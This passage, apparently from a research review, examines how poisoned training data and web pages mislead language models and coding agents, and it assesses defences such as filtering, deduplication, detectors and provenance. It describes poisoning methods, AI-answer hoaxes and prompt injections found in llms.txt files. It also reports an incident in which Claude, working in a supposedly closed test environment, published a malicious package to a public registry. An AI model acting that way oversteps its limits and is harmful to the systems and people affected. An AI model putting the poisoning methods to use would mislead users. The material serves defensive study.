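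A capable agent could find Thinlib's real default by reading the library's code, even if it had never seen the library before. In the runs where Opus refused the package from the local server, it had first unpacked the package and read the code. This would work only when the code is available. A company that offers its product as an online service usually keeps the code on its own servers, so an agent would have to rely on the documentation or test the service.

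## What has been observed on the open web and in deployed assistants

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the false text into the training set or the database themselves. An attacker on the open web would first have to get it past site owners, crawlers and filters. Two teams have estimated how often that would work, without poisoning anything real. In a few documented cases, public assistants did repeat invented claims, but the claims reached them through search, so these cases are evidence about retrieval rather than training.

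### Expired domains and copies of Wikipedia

Research on poisoning had mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could. They began with image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions; users download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy. In 2023, control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million images, would have cost $60 a year.

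The team bought a few expired domains from each of these datasets, and their server logs then showed more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60 percent of cases, this changed the label the model gave to a chosen picture.

This work also produced the estimate, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia is vulnerable. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so the team could use past edits to estimate when each article would be copied. They calculated the figure from these times and records of how long editors take to undo bad edits, without making any edits themselves. Bans and limits on rapid editing would lower the figure, while repeated attempts on the same article would raise it.

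Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often more exposed. Of 35 other languages the team analysed, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3 percent. The main reason was that a small edition takes less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a given article will be copied. Small editions usually also have few genuine documents, which is a separate weakness.

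Carlini and colleagues checked two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had already poisoned them through expired domains, and found none. The maintainers of six datasets have since published checksums that let users detect altered images, so the prices are now mainly of historical interest.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining corpus. Most of the rest comes from ordinary web pages, many of which let visitors add text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, estimates how often a comment planted on such a page would end up in a corpus.

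The team sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training sets. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, then extracted the text and applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Each percentage in the table is a share of the pages that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
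| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives a chance of 0.13 percent for a page picked at random from the crawl. Most of the loss comes from the first stage, because 29 pages in 30 have no comments. A comment already on a page has about a 4 percent chance of reaching the corpus. The 190,000 attempts needed to plant 250 documents therefore include many pages with nowhere to write a comment. Only about 6,300 of the attempts would produce a comment that appears on a page.

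Posting that many comments with software would not be expensive, but keeping them online might be harder. The team posted only to test sites on their own computers, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, only about 23 percent accepted comments from people without an account. Production crawlers and filters may also differ from the ones tested.

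The filters did little to separate planted comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed all the filters 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted ones. This is not surprising, because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of a page. Rewording the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly raise the pass rate.

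Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. The team imitated this step with GPT-4o-mini and measured how much of the planted material survived. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65 percent of documents. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2 percent, and the trigger for a backdoor meant to elicit harmful answers survived in 6.7 percent. Rewriting would therefore remove much of what the best-known backdoor experiments planted, but it would leave most false statements in place and might even make them read better.

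### What the comments did to models

The same team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with planted comments that favoured one of two well-known companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When planted comments made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens, the largest model did so 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model.

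Most of this effect disappeared after fine-tuning on clean conversations. The largest model's figure fell to 53.6 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for the clean version. At the highest poisoning rate, 0.1 percent, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the original effect and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size when they planted a command, so larger models may not always be easier to poison. But the two teams planted very different things, and a vague preference for Boeing may be easier to train away than a specific command.

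Even the lowest rate, 0.001 percent, required many comments. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that rate amounts to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the study. If 4 percent of comments survived into the corpus, an attacker would have to post about 260,000. These experiments do not support the inference, sometimes drawn from the 250-document result and the survival estimate together, that a few hundred comments would change the opinion a model expresses of a large company.

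An attacker would need to post about 1,000 comments to match the 40 genuine documents for an obscure library like Thinlib, compared with about a million to match Widelib's 40,000. But this calculation treats a two-sentence comment under a travel blog as equal to a page of the manual. A model may well give the comment less weight, since models can learn to favour text that appears to come from a reliable source. The team expects planted text to saturate smaller human languages more easily than English, though it trained models only on English.

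### Repositories and package pages

The estimate of 0.13 percent does not apply to code. Anyone can open a repository or publish a package with a page describing it, so an attacker would not need someone else's comment section. The later stages also differ, because code collections can come from other archives and go through other filters. The survival rate for repositories would have to be measured separately and could be far higher or lower.

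Whether false material about an obscure library reaches a model depends a lot on how developers choose what to collect. The StarCoder 2 team built its documentation set from lists of popular libraries, which would probably have left out Thinlib's manual and any false copy of it. A team that wants a model to know a rare language takes nearly everything instead. Giagnorio and colleagues trained on 262 MoonBit repositories when GitHub held about 400. A planted repository would have had a good chance of being included and would have made up a noticeable part of the set.

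Crawlers are not hard to attract. *Feeding the Crawlers*, a 2026 IETF slide deck, describes a text-heavy website for a fictitious company. The site answered a billion requests in five months, more than three-quarters of them from five bots. But crawling is only an early stage, and in the comment study most crawled pages failed a later filter.

### Three hoaxes that assistants repeated

False claims reach AI assistants much faster through search than through training. Three people or groups have published invented claims and then asked AI assistants about them. The results of all three tests became public in 2026.

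In February, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain wrote a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking in less than 24 hours, but Claude did not repeat it.

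eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* attributes the case to the assistants' live web searches. Their training data had not been poisoned, despite Schneier's title, since companies do not retrain and release their models overnight. Some answers included a warning that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the assistants seemed to give it more weight.

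Ron Stoner falsely claimed to be the world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a card game that has no world championship as far as he knows. He set up a website with a press release about his victory and cited it in a paragraph he added to the game's Wikipedia article. An assistant that searched for the champion would find two sources that agreed, both written by Stoner. He reports that several leading models named him as champion.

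The third hoax was part of China's annual consumer-rights broadcast on 15 March. According to a summary by the blogger aritang, an industry insider working with the programme invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, whose features included "quantum entanglement sensing". A cheap program wrote articles about it and posted them to social media accounts. Two hours later, a major Chinese model recommended the wristband and cited one of the articles.

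| Invented claim | What was planted | Systems that repeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog ranking | One page | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews |
| Card-game champion | One website and one Wikipedia edit | Several chatbots, not named |
| Smart wristband | 11 articles over three days | One Chinese model at first, then two platforms, not named |

All three began in data voids. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's statistics showed practically no searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, and Stoner chose his question because he thought only about ten useful sources on it existed. Later in the wristband test, after all 11 articles were online, the insider asked for a good health wristband without naming the Apollo-9, and two platforms featured that device prominently. Plenty of people have written about wristbands, so a planted page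 can sometimes succeed on a crowded subject too. It would help to know how many platforms the insider asked.

### What happened when other pages appeared

Some of these answers changed once other people wrote about the same subject. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, Pierre-Louis asked Germain about Katie Notopoulos, a rival at Business Insider who had published a page that ranked herself first. An assistant still gave Germain's name as its answer. He thought this was mainly because several pages mentioned him by then, including his own BBC article, even though that article said the ranking was false.

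This is the closest the field has to a test of how competing pages affect a planted one, and it fits the idea that a planted page does best without competition. The test is rather odd, however, because the competing pages protected another false claim. An article that debunks a claim also repeats it, so a retriever that scores pages by similarity to the question will probably rank both the debunking pages and the pages that make the claim highly.

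Later answers were better. Gizmodo found that Google had stopped naming any hot-dog champion and that ChatGPT, when pressed, called the story misinformation. Assistants now describe the Apollo-9 as the fake product from the broadcast, which aritang attributes to the amount of news coverage rather than any new ability to spot fakes. The companies may also have corrected these well-known cases by hand. But during the interview with Pierre-Louis, Google was still repeating another of Germain's inventions, about traffic officers who perform with hula hoops, which presumably fewer people had written about.

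A false page about Thinlib would be more like the hula hoop case than the hot dog case, because no national broadcaster is going to expose it and the few people who know the right default may never see the wrong answer.

Stoner's Wikipedia edit is also relevant to training. By his account, it stayed up from early 2025 until he published the story in 2026, then disappeared within minutes. Carlini and colleagues had assumed that an attacker would need to time an edit carefully, because editors usually undo vandalism quickly. But Wikipedia makes copies of its content twice a month, so an edit that lasts a year ends up in about two dozen of them without careful timing. Models trained on those copies may have learned that Stoner is the champion, but someone would have to ask them with search turned off to show this.

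Most people who do this for a living are advertisers. The Chinese broadcast covered firms that sell places in chatbots' answers, and one manager claimed more than 200 clients within a year. Germain mentioned a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's ranking of itself in about 44 percent of cases. Google now classifies attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search as spam. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), this wording dates from 15 May 2026 and extended existing rules without adding new ones.

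### Documentation that names packages nobody owns

Unlike a false hot-dog ranking, which does its readers no harm, a false installation guide may lead a coding agent to run an attacker's program.

Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models and agents. It often points to documentation or gives installation commands. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, September 2026) describes an Israeli start-up's scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. The start-up found 8,265 such files, counting those in a longer variant of the format. 120 of them, each on a different site, named a software package or web domain that nobody had registered.

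Anyone could have registered those names. The researchers registered a handful of them and uploaded packages that only contacted the researchers' server when they ran. The first response came within an hour, from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

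Nothing suggests that an attacker wrote any of the 120 files. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists more ordinary explanations, such as copying mistakes, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation that a model had made up. By the definitions used here, these files are genuine documents with errors, and an attacker could exploit them by registering the missing name, without planting a document.

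This also gets around most of the protections that work against planted pages. The file is on the company's own website, so it would pass a provenance check, and more genuine pages would not help if they repeated the same dead name. Agents are good at spotting imitations of famous package names, but that would not help much here because a small vendor's package is not an imitation.

Installation counts can include automated security scanners. Sophos' *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* describes an incident, documented by Anthropic, in which Claude was working in what was supposed to be a closed test environment. Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on the public registry. It then registered the name there and uploaded a malicious version. The package was online for about an hour and ended up on 15 systems, one of which was a security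 company's scanner that automatically installs new packages to study them. Some of the few dozen responses to the start-up's packages may also have come from scanners, so the record of what started each installation is better evidence than the total.

The Anthropic case also means that the "attacker" who registers a missing name could be any agent with internet access and a badly specified goal, not just a person.

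### How much of this is deliberate?

Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) offers a rough base rate for deliberate planting. The organisation searched 584,107 of these files for instructions aimed at models. Ten looked like serious prompt injections, and staff confirmed four after reading them. Technically minded people wrote all four to make a point or a joke; one asked the reader to become a catgirl. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product.

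Deliberate attacks in these files seem very rare, while at least 1.5 percent of the files in the start-up's sample contained a dangerous mistake. The two figures come from different kinds of website and measure different things. Common Crawl searched for particular phrases, which can find commands but not false statements. A wrong default value planted in one of the files would have looked like any other line of documentation.

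The same analysis suggests that honest errors are common partly because many of the files are written carelessly. Software templates generated about two-thirds of them, and 1.4 percent still contained traces of a chatbot's draft, most often a placeholder for the company's name. Common Crawl also looked at 32 sites whose llms.txt files listed its own crawler as not allowed. It could check the actual access rules of 31, and none of them blocked the crawler. Few people read these files, so errors are rarely corrected. One earlier survey that the organisation cites found that 97 percent of them had never been requested, though the start-up's results show that agents do read some.

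An error can also spread without an attacker. In January 2026 the security company Aikido reported that an invented package name had spread to 237 GitHub repositories, largely because developers copied model-written instruction files for coding agents. A simple count of documents would treat these copies of one mistake as 237 sources in agreement. If the files went into a training set, removing exact duplicates would miss the copies that people had edited or translated. A model could then learn the name from an earlier model's mistake, and nothing in the data would distinguish this from deliberate poisoning.

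### Propaganda: deliberate seeding or a lack of better sources?

The most developed argument about cause concerns political propaganda. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and have few human readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of their answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems, and that this was working.

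Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They questioned four chatbots and found that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites, usually with a warning that the material was disputed. The references appeared mainly where reliable outlets had published little, so the team thought a shortage of good sources explained the results better than successful seeding.

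Differences in the questions could explain much of the gap between a third and 5 percent. NewsGuard started from false claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a person trying to spread the claim. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a chatbot can fail, but a bad way to estimate how often ordinary users get a false answer. The Harvard audit is more useful for that estimate, although it also covered only a small set of questions.

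The two explanations also overlap. Seeding adds planted documents, and a data void leaves few genuine ones to offset them, so under frequency matching both make the false answer more likely. Someone has to write the false pages in either case, but whether those pages change the answer depends on what other pages cover the topic. Sadeghi, writing for NewsGuard, also treats thin coverage as part of the problem.

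The two sides differ on intent and on what to do about it. If seeding is the main cause, search companies should find and remove the networks. If scarcity is the main cause, removing one network will leave the gap open for the next, as Golebiewski and boyd argued about search engines, and it would be better to publish reliable pages. An experiment could help decide this by publishing accurate pages on a random half of a set of poorly covered claims and testing whether chatbots improve on that half. The hot-dog and wristband cases point towards scarcity, since the answers improved after coverage appeared, but both were famous by then.

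The scarcity explanation seems even more plausible for software documentation. The start-up's 120 files and the 237 repositories both involve wrong package names that nobody is known to have planted. This situation could change quickly if criminals begin registering such names routinely, because the gaps they would exploit already exist.

### What single cases leave out

The hoaxes can't show how often planted claims succeed, because each hoaxer picked a question that suited the purpose and failed hoaxes are rarely reported. Notopoulos's failure became known only because Germain's success was already news, so many other failures could have gone unreported.

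The larger studies measure rates against known totals, but they address other questions. The start-up's scan counts missing names at big companies, which have more staff to maintain their documentation than Thinlib's volunteers do. The comment study estimates the odds of getting into a corpus, but not how many people are trying. The propaganda audits measure false answers about politics, where journalists and fact-checkers are at least looking for them.

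To estimate how common the attack is in code, researchers could draw a few hundred little-used libraries at random from a package registry, ask several assistants about the libraries' defaults and required arguments, and check the answers against the source code. For each wrong answer, they could then look up the pages the assistant had read. Most of the errors would probably be guesses or come from outdated tutorials, but even a handful traced to pages whose false content had no innocent explanation would give the first real estimate.

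## Tests of defences: filtering, provenance and checking the code

The available defences depend on what the defender controls. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2024) sorts them by stage. Before training, someone who controls the data can restrict it to trusted sources or remove suspicious examples. During or after training, someone who controls the model can look for traces of poisoning inside it, or train it further on clean data. Most programmers control neither the data nor the model, so they can only check the code the model writes for them.

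### Filters that check the form of a file

Developers discard much of the data they collect before training, mostly using simple rules. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* excluded code files with more than 100,000 lines and, in most languages, files in which letters made up less than a quarter of the characters. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes an earlier model, also tested filtering files by their proportion of comments. This removed 20 percent of the data by volume.

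Such rules can work badly for unusual languages. The StarCoder 2 team had to relax the rule about letters for WebAssembly and one assembly language because of their syntax. After inspecting samples, the team and its volunteers also dropped 39 languages.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters remove deliberately corrupted material. They used Poison Fountain, a service for website owners who oppose AI training. It answers crawlers with text and code that look normal but contain errors. The team collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked a sample by hand. About two-thirds of the code documents had a defect, such as a misused function or broken logic. They then ran the responses through four public filtering pipelines. The table shows the percentage that each pipeline kept, with genuine GitHub files and technical documentation for comparison.

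| Material | StarCoder 2 (code) | FineWeb (text) | C4 (text) | DCLM (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6 | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Genuine | 95.0 | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |

The code filter hardly distinguished defective code from sound code. Of the code documents the team had checked by hand, 66.5 percent were defective before filtering and 65.2 percent afterwards. This is unsurprising, since 99.7 percent of the Poison Fountain code was syntactically valid.

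For an obscure library, FineWeb's filtering is worse than no filtering, because the pipeline kept false documentation 43 times as often as genuine documentation. Most of that difference came from a rule that most words must contain a letter. If the same rates applied to Thinlib's 40 genuine pages and 40 planted ones, about five planted pages would survive and probably no genuine ones. The genuine documentation came from only seven projects, so other libraries might fare better. Companies also use private filters that the team could not test.

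A filter based on meaning would have to identify defects reliably. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects and measured their agreement with human annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored 0.16 to 0.57, while the three annotators scored 0.92 among themselves. Defects involving an obscure library would probably be even harder to find, since neither a model nor an annotator is likely to know the library's defaults.

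### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates helps against an attacker who posts the same page many times. Exact matching compares hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, so a single changed character defeats it. Near-duplicate removal is more tolerant. The version behind The Stack v2 splits each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates how many of them two files share:

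*J* = (runs that occur in both files) / (runs that occur in either file).

It groups files for which *J* is at least about 0.7 and keeps one file from each group.

Suppose an attacker adds 20 copies of one false page to the 40 genuine pages about Thinlib. Near-duplicate removal would leave one copy, and under frequency matching the probability of the false answer would fall from 33 percent to about 2 percent. If the 20 false pages were worded differently, the filter would keep them all. It might also remove genuine pages, because people who write about a small library often copy its introduction and examples. If it cut the genuine pages to ten and kept all 20 false ones, the probability of the false answer would rise to 67 percent.

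Attackers can easily avoid posting exact copies. Poison Fountain writes a new response to every request, and 98 percent of the sampled responses were unique. Removing duplicates also made no difference to the planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, probably because each comment was on a different page.

It also matters which copy deduplication keeps. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) ran the near-duplicate removal script from the project behind The Stack on the edit histories of 306 public repositories and a smaller set of mature ones. The script keeps whichever version it reads first, which was the current version for only 40 to 52 percent of files. If a maintainer had corrected a false default, the script could discard the correction and keep the error. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised the figure to 94 percent,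 but it would also favour an attacker who changed a page shortly before collection. The Stack v2 took only one version of each repository, so the problem affects newer datasets that include whole histories.

### Detectors and trigger-free poison

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, August 2025) tested three detectors on poisoned code without triggers. The training set paired 1,200 English descriptions with Python code. Working but vulnerable code replaced secure code in 5 to 20 percent of the pairs.

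Two of the detectors examine a model that has already trained on the data. Spectral signatures, which Wang and colleagues also tested, look for outliers along the directions in which the model's internal representations vary most. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups by which of the model's neurons they activate, and treats one group as poisoned. The third, Semgrep, is a static analysis tool that examines only the code.

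The table shows the results as percentages. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flagged. The figures for spectral signatures are for CodeT5+, the model on which that method worked best.

| Poisoning rate | Spectral signatures: precision | Spectral signatures: recall | Semgrep: precision | Semgrep: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
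| 5% | 14 | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| 10% | 21 | 21 | 54 | 61 |
| 15% | 42 | 25 | 68 | 61 |
| 20% | 50 | 25 | 80 | 62 |

A common summary of the two measures is the F1 score,

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures, 0.40 for activation clustering and 0.70 for Semgrep, all at a poisoning rate of 20 percent. Activation clustering was also unstable. On completely clean data, some versions of it flagged more than half of the examples.

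Semgrep's recall hardly changed as the poisoning rate rose. Its precision increased mainly because there was more poisoned code to find, so precision would be very low at realistic poisoning rates. On the clean dataset, Semgrep flagged 91 of 1,200 examples. With the same error rates on a million files, 1,000 of them poisoned, it would flag about 76,000, of which only about 600 would be poisoned.

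Semgrep also had the advantage of checking for well-known types of vulnerability. It cannot detect an insecure Thinlib setting unless somebody writes a rule for it. CodeQL, another scanner, gave identical alerts for clean code and for the altered Java functions that Xiao and colleagues tested.

Detectors that compare examples with each other do worst when few examples are planted. Spectral signatures removed none of the planted examples in the low-rate experiments by Wang and colleagues. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that ten poisoned examples were effectively undetectable in a code retriever's training data.

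### Auditing a finished model

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* introduces CodeScan, which checks a model for poisoning without needing its training data. The user names a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete with secure code. CodeScan adds one candidate token at a time to the end of each program and has the model continue. If the same code structure keeps appearing in the continuations, a second language model judges whether that structure contains the vulnerability.

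The developers tested CodeScan on 117 models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters, for three well-known vulnerabilities. Its F1 score averaged about 0.98, and the average scan took a little under an hour. CodeScan wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models (7.4 percent). It worked whether or not the poisoning used a trigger, which is an improvement over detectors that search training data.

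However, CodeScan can only find what its user thinks to look for. The judging model can recognise a disabled certificate check because its training data covers certificates, but it would have no basis for flagging a false default for Thinlib. Repetition would not reveal the attack either, because a clean model that had learned the true default would also repeat it every time.

### Rare documents look suspicious

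Outlier detection relies on normal examples resembling each other and poisoned ones looking different. A popular library has thousands of similar pages, so an odd one stands out. Thinlib has only 40 genuine pages in a training set of a billion documents, too few for a detector to learn what a normal Thinlib page looks like. Because those pages contain names that appear nowhere else, they look like outliers themselves. In the small demonstration by Jagielski and colleagues, a defence of this kind discarded the genuine points and kept the false ones.

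Perplexity filters, which treat unpredictable text as suspect, have the same difficulty in specialist fields. In tests on financial questions, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) found that the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones. A filter for high perplexity missed every planted document, and a filter for low perplexity would have removed the most reliable genuine texts. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested poisoned examples of written reasoning and found that a threshold that caught 15 percent of them also removed 18 percent of the clean examples.

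A filter's value therefore depends on both error rates. If it removes a share *r* of the *k* planted documents and a share *f* of the *g* genuine ones, the planted share of what remains is

*k*(1 − *r*) / [*k*(1 − *r*) + *g*(1 − *f*)].

The table applies this to Thinlib with 20 planted documents. The last row uses the error rates from *Thought-Transfer*.

| Planted documents removed | Genuine documents removed | Planted left | Genuine left | Planted share |
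|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 90% | 5% | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| 30% | 5% | 14 | 38 | 27% |
| 15% | 18% | 17 | 33 | 34% |

Catching 90 percent of the planted documents makes a real difference, but catching 30 percent achieves little. The filter in the last row leaves the dataset slightly worse than before. Even the 90 percent filter may not protect a particular fact. If it cuts the planted pages about a default from 20 to two, and only two genuine pages mention that default and both survive, the planted pages still make up half of the evidence about it. But if a model learns nothing from fewer than, say, ten false pages, the same cut would stop the attack completely.

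### What provenance can prove

Provenance is a checkable record of where a document came from, who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it. Unlike an outlier detector, a provenance check works equally well regardless of the number of documents.

For source code, the most developed form of identifier is the SWHID, or Software Hash Identifier. SWHID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that anyone can compute it from the file itself, without a central authority. A folder's identifier depends on everything inside it. The identifier of a commit, a saved change to a project, also depends on all the commits before it, so altering an old version changes the identifiers of everything that came later.

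The scheme comes from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. It covers more than 50 billion items and became an international standard in April 2025, according to Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)*. The Stack v2 drew mainly on this archive, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The dataset's developers let programmers ask for the removal of their code. *Common Corpus* (2025), a later collection that reuses code from The Stack, links the code to its original location on GitHub.

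Such records are most useful after somebody has discovered an attack. If a repository turns out to be malicious, the developer can remove everything that came from it and identify the models trained on it. A hash of the content alone would not be enough for a source like Poison Fountain, whose content never repeats. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had to use crawl records to show that its pages were in Common Crawl.

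Digital signatures can identify the author, which hashes cannot do. A maintainer signs each release with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Dated snapshots record when a page existed. A developer could compare two snapshots taken six months apart and look more closely at any page about Thinlib that appeared or changed in between.

Security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend several of these measures. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *AI Data Security* (May 2025) advises organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to check data against hashes. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that every change be recorded in a signed log whose entries cannot be deleted. It suggests that buyers of datasets and models consider asking for certification that these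 contain no known compromised data. It also notes that content credentials, which attach a signed history to a file, do not on their own show whether the content is "true".

Even a file with a perfect record of origin may be out of date and contain bugs that a newer version has fixed. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) deals with hidden vulnerabilities in pretraining datasets such as The Stack v2. Chopra credits Jahanshahi and Mockus with showing that 17 percent of the files in that dataset had a newer version in their repository, and that some of the newer versions fixed bugs.

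European law requires much less detail. The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The law firm Pinsent Masons says companies must list the websites that supplied the most data. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, and AI Tech Connect reports that the Commission's powers to enforce it took effect a year later.

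WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says that the template for these summaries is meant to support the enforcement of copyright and data protection law. A site with 40 pages about Thinlib, whether accurate or false, would be far too small to appear in a list of the largest sources.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
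|---|---|---|
| Source identifier (SWHID) | The file is exactly the one in the archive | Who wrote it and whether it is right |
| Signed release | The holder of the key approved this version | Whether someone stole the key, and whether the holder made a mistake |
| Dated snapshot | The page existed on that date | Whether it was already false |
| Dataset record | Where the developer obtained each file | Whether the source was honest |
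| EU summary | The main types and largest sources of data | Everything about individual pages |

Provenance labels might also lead a model to give planted pages less weight, as the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested, but only if attackers could not forge the labels.

### Corroboration and the maintainer's word

Developers could also require several independent sources to agree before accepting a claim. This works well for a popular subject. In the retrieval example, 200 genuine pages stated Widelib's default and three planted pages contradicted them. The true default easily meets a three-source requirement, and the genuine pages outnumber the planted ones by about 67 to one.

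For Thinlib, the same test rejects the correct default, because only two genuine pages state it, and accepts the attacker's value if the attacker's three pages appear to be independent. A stricter test that required ten sources would reject both values, and the model would learn nothing about the setting. Many facts about small libraries have a single source, the maintainer, and any rule that requires more than one will discard them.

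It is also hard to tell whether sources are independent, as Stoner's hoax and the 237 repositories with the same invented package name showed. Training a model to discount exact copies may not help it discount reworded ones.

For obscure subjects, it makes more sense to trust whoever is in a position to know. A developer could give priority to the maintainer's documentation and use other pages only where they do not contradict it. This is simple in retrieval, where the operator can restrict a search about Thinlib to the project's official site. The attacker's pages would then have no effect, however many there were.

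Giving official pages priority is harder in pretraining, where the model sees all the pages mixed together. Suppose one official page states the true default and 20 planted pages state a false one. Under frequency matching, the official page would have to count as much as 380 ordinary pages to bring the probability of the false answer down to 5 percent, since 20 / (20 + 380) = 0.05. Showing the model the same page 380 times might only teach it to recite the page. Removing the pages that contradict the official page, or generating many differently worded documents from the official page, would be better.

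If the maintainer's website has absolute priority, an attacker who takes it over controls every answer, rather than one page among many. A small project may rely on one volunteer's password, or on an internet domain that the volunteer forgets to renew. Signatures help if the maintainer keeps the key somewhere other than the web server. A waiting period for changes would also give the maintainer time to notice a break-in, but it would delay honest corrections. Neither measure helps when the maintainer is wrong, as were the companies whose own websites named packages that did not exist.

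The library's source code is better corroboration than another web page. A default value is often written in the function's definition, where a program can read it and compare it with the documentation. This check needs only one genuine source, and it would catch a false page even on the official site, unless the attacker had also changed the code. An attacker who can change the code could harm the library's users without poisoning a model.

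### Checking what the model writes

People who do not control a model's training data can still check the code it writes. Retrieving documentation improved models' calls to rare functions, but it cannot replace these checks because the retrieved page may be false.

| Planted error | Compiling or running | Tests | Package-registry lookup | Security scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that does not exist | Usually catches it | Catch it if they reach it | No | No |
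| False default that changes the result | No | Catch it if they cover it | No | No |
| Insecure setting in a popular library | No | Rarely | No | Often catches it |
| Insecure setting in Thinlib | No | Rarely | No | Only with a special rule |
| Package that nobody has registered | Catches it | Catch it | Catches it | Sometimes |
| Package that the attacker has registered | No | Rarely | No | Only after someone reports it |

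Compiling a program catches many invented names before anyone runs it. In Python, a call to a missing function usually causes an error only when the program reaches that line, so somebody has to run the code to find it. One Poison Fountain example has valid syntax but reverses two branches, so it writes an empty value when there is data to save. A test that saved a record and read it back would reveal the error.

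The usefulness of a test depends on what its writer knows. If a model has learned that Thinlib's timeout is 30 seconds when it is really 30 milliseconds, it may write the same mistake into both the program and the test. The test would still fail if it ran against the real library, but many programmers replace outside libraries with simple stand-ins during testing. If the stand-in were built from the false documentation, the test would pass despite the error.

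A registry lookup only shows that a package exists, so it stops being useful once an attacker has registered the invented name. A cautious company would also check the package's age and owner, or allow only packages that a person has approved. An approved list may exclude Thinlib at first, but adding one library takes a few minutes. An automatic check against a database of known vulnerabilities would also have caught the dangerous versions that every agent installed in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment.

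Insecure settings in obscure libraries are the hardest case, because the program works and no scanner has a rule for them. A library's maintainer could publish such rules with the library. This would take some effort, but the rules would protect every user, regardless of how a model had learned the setting.
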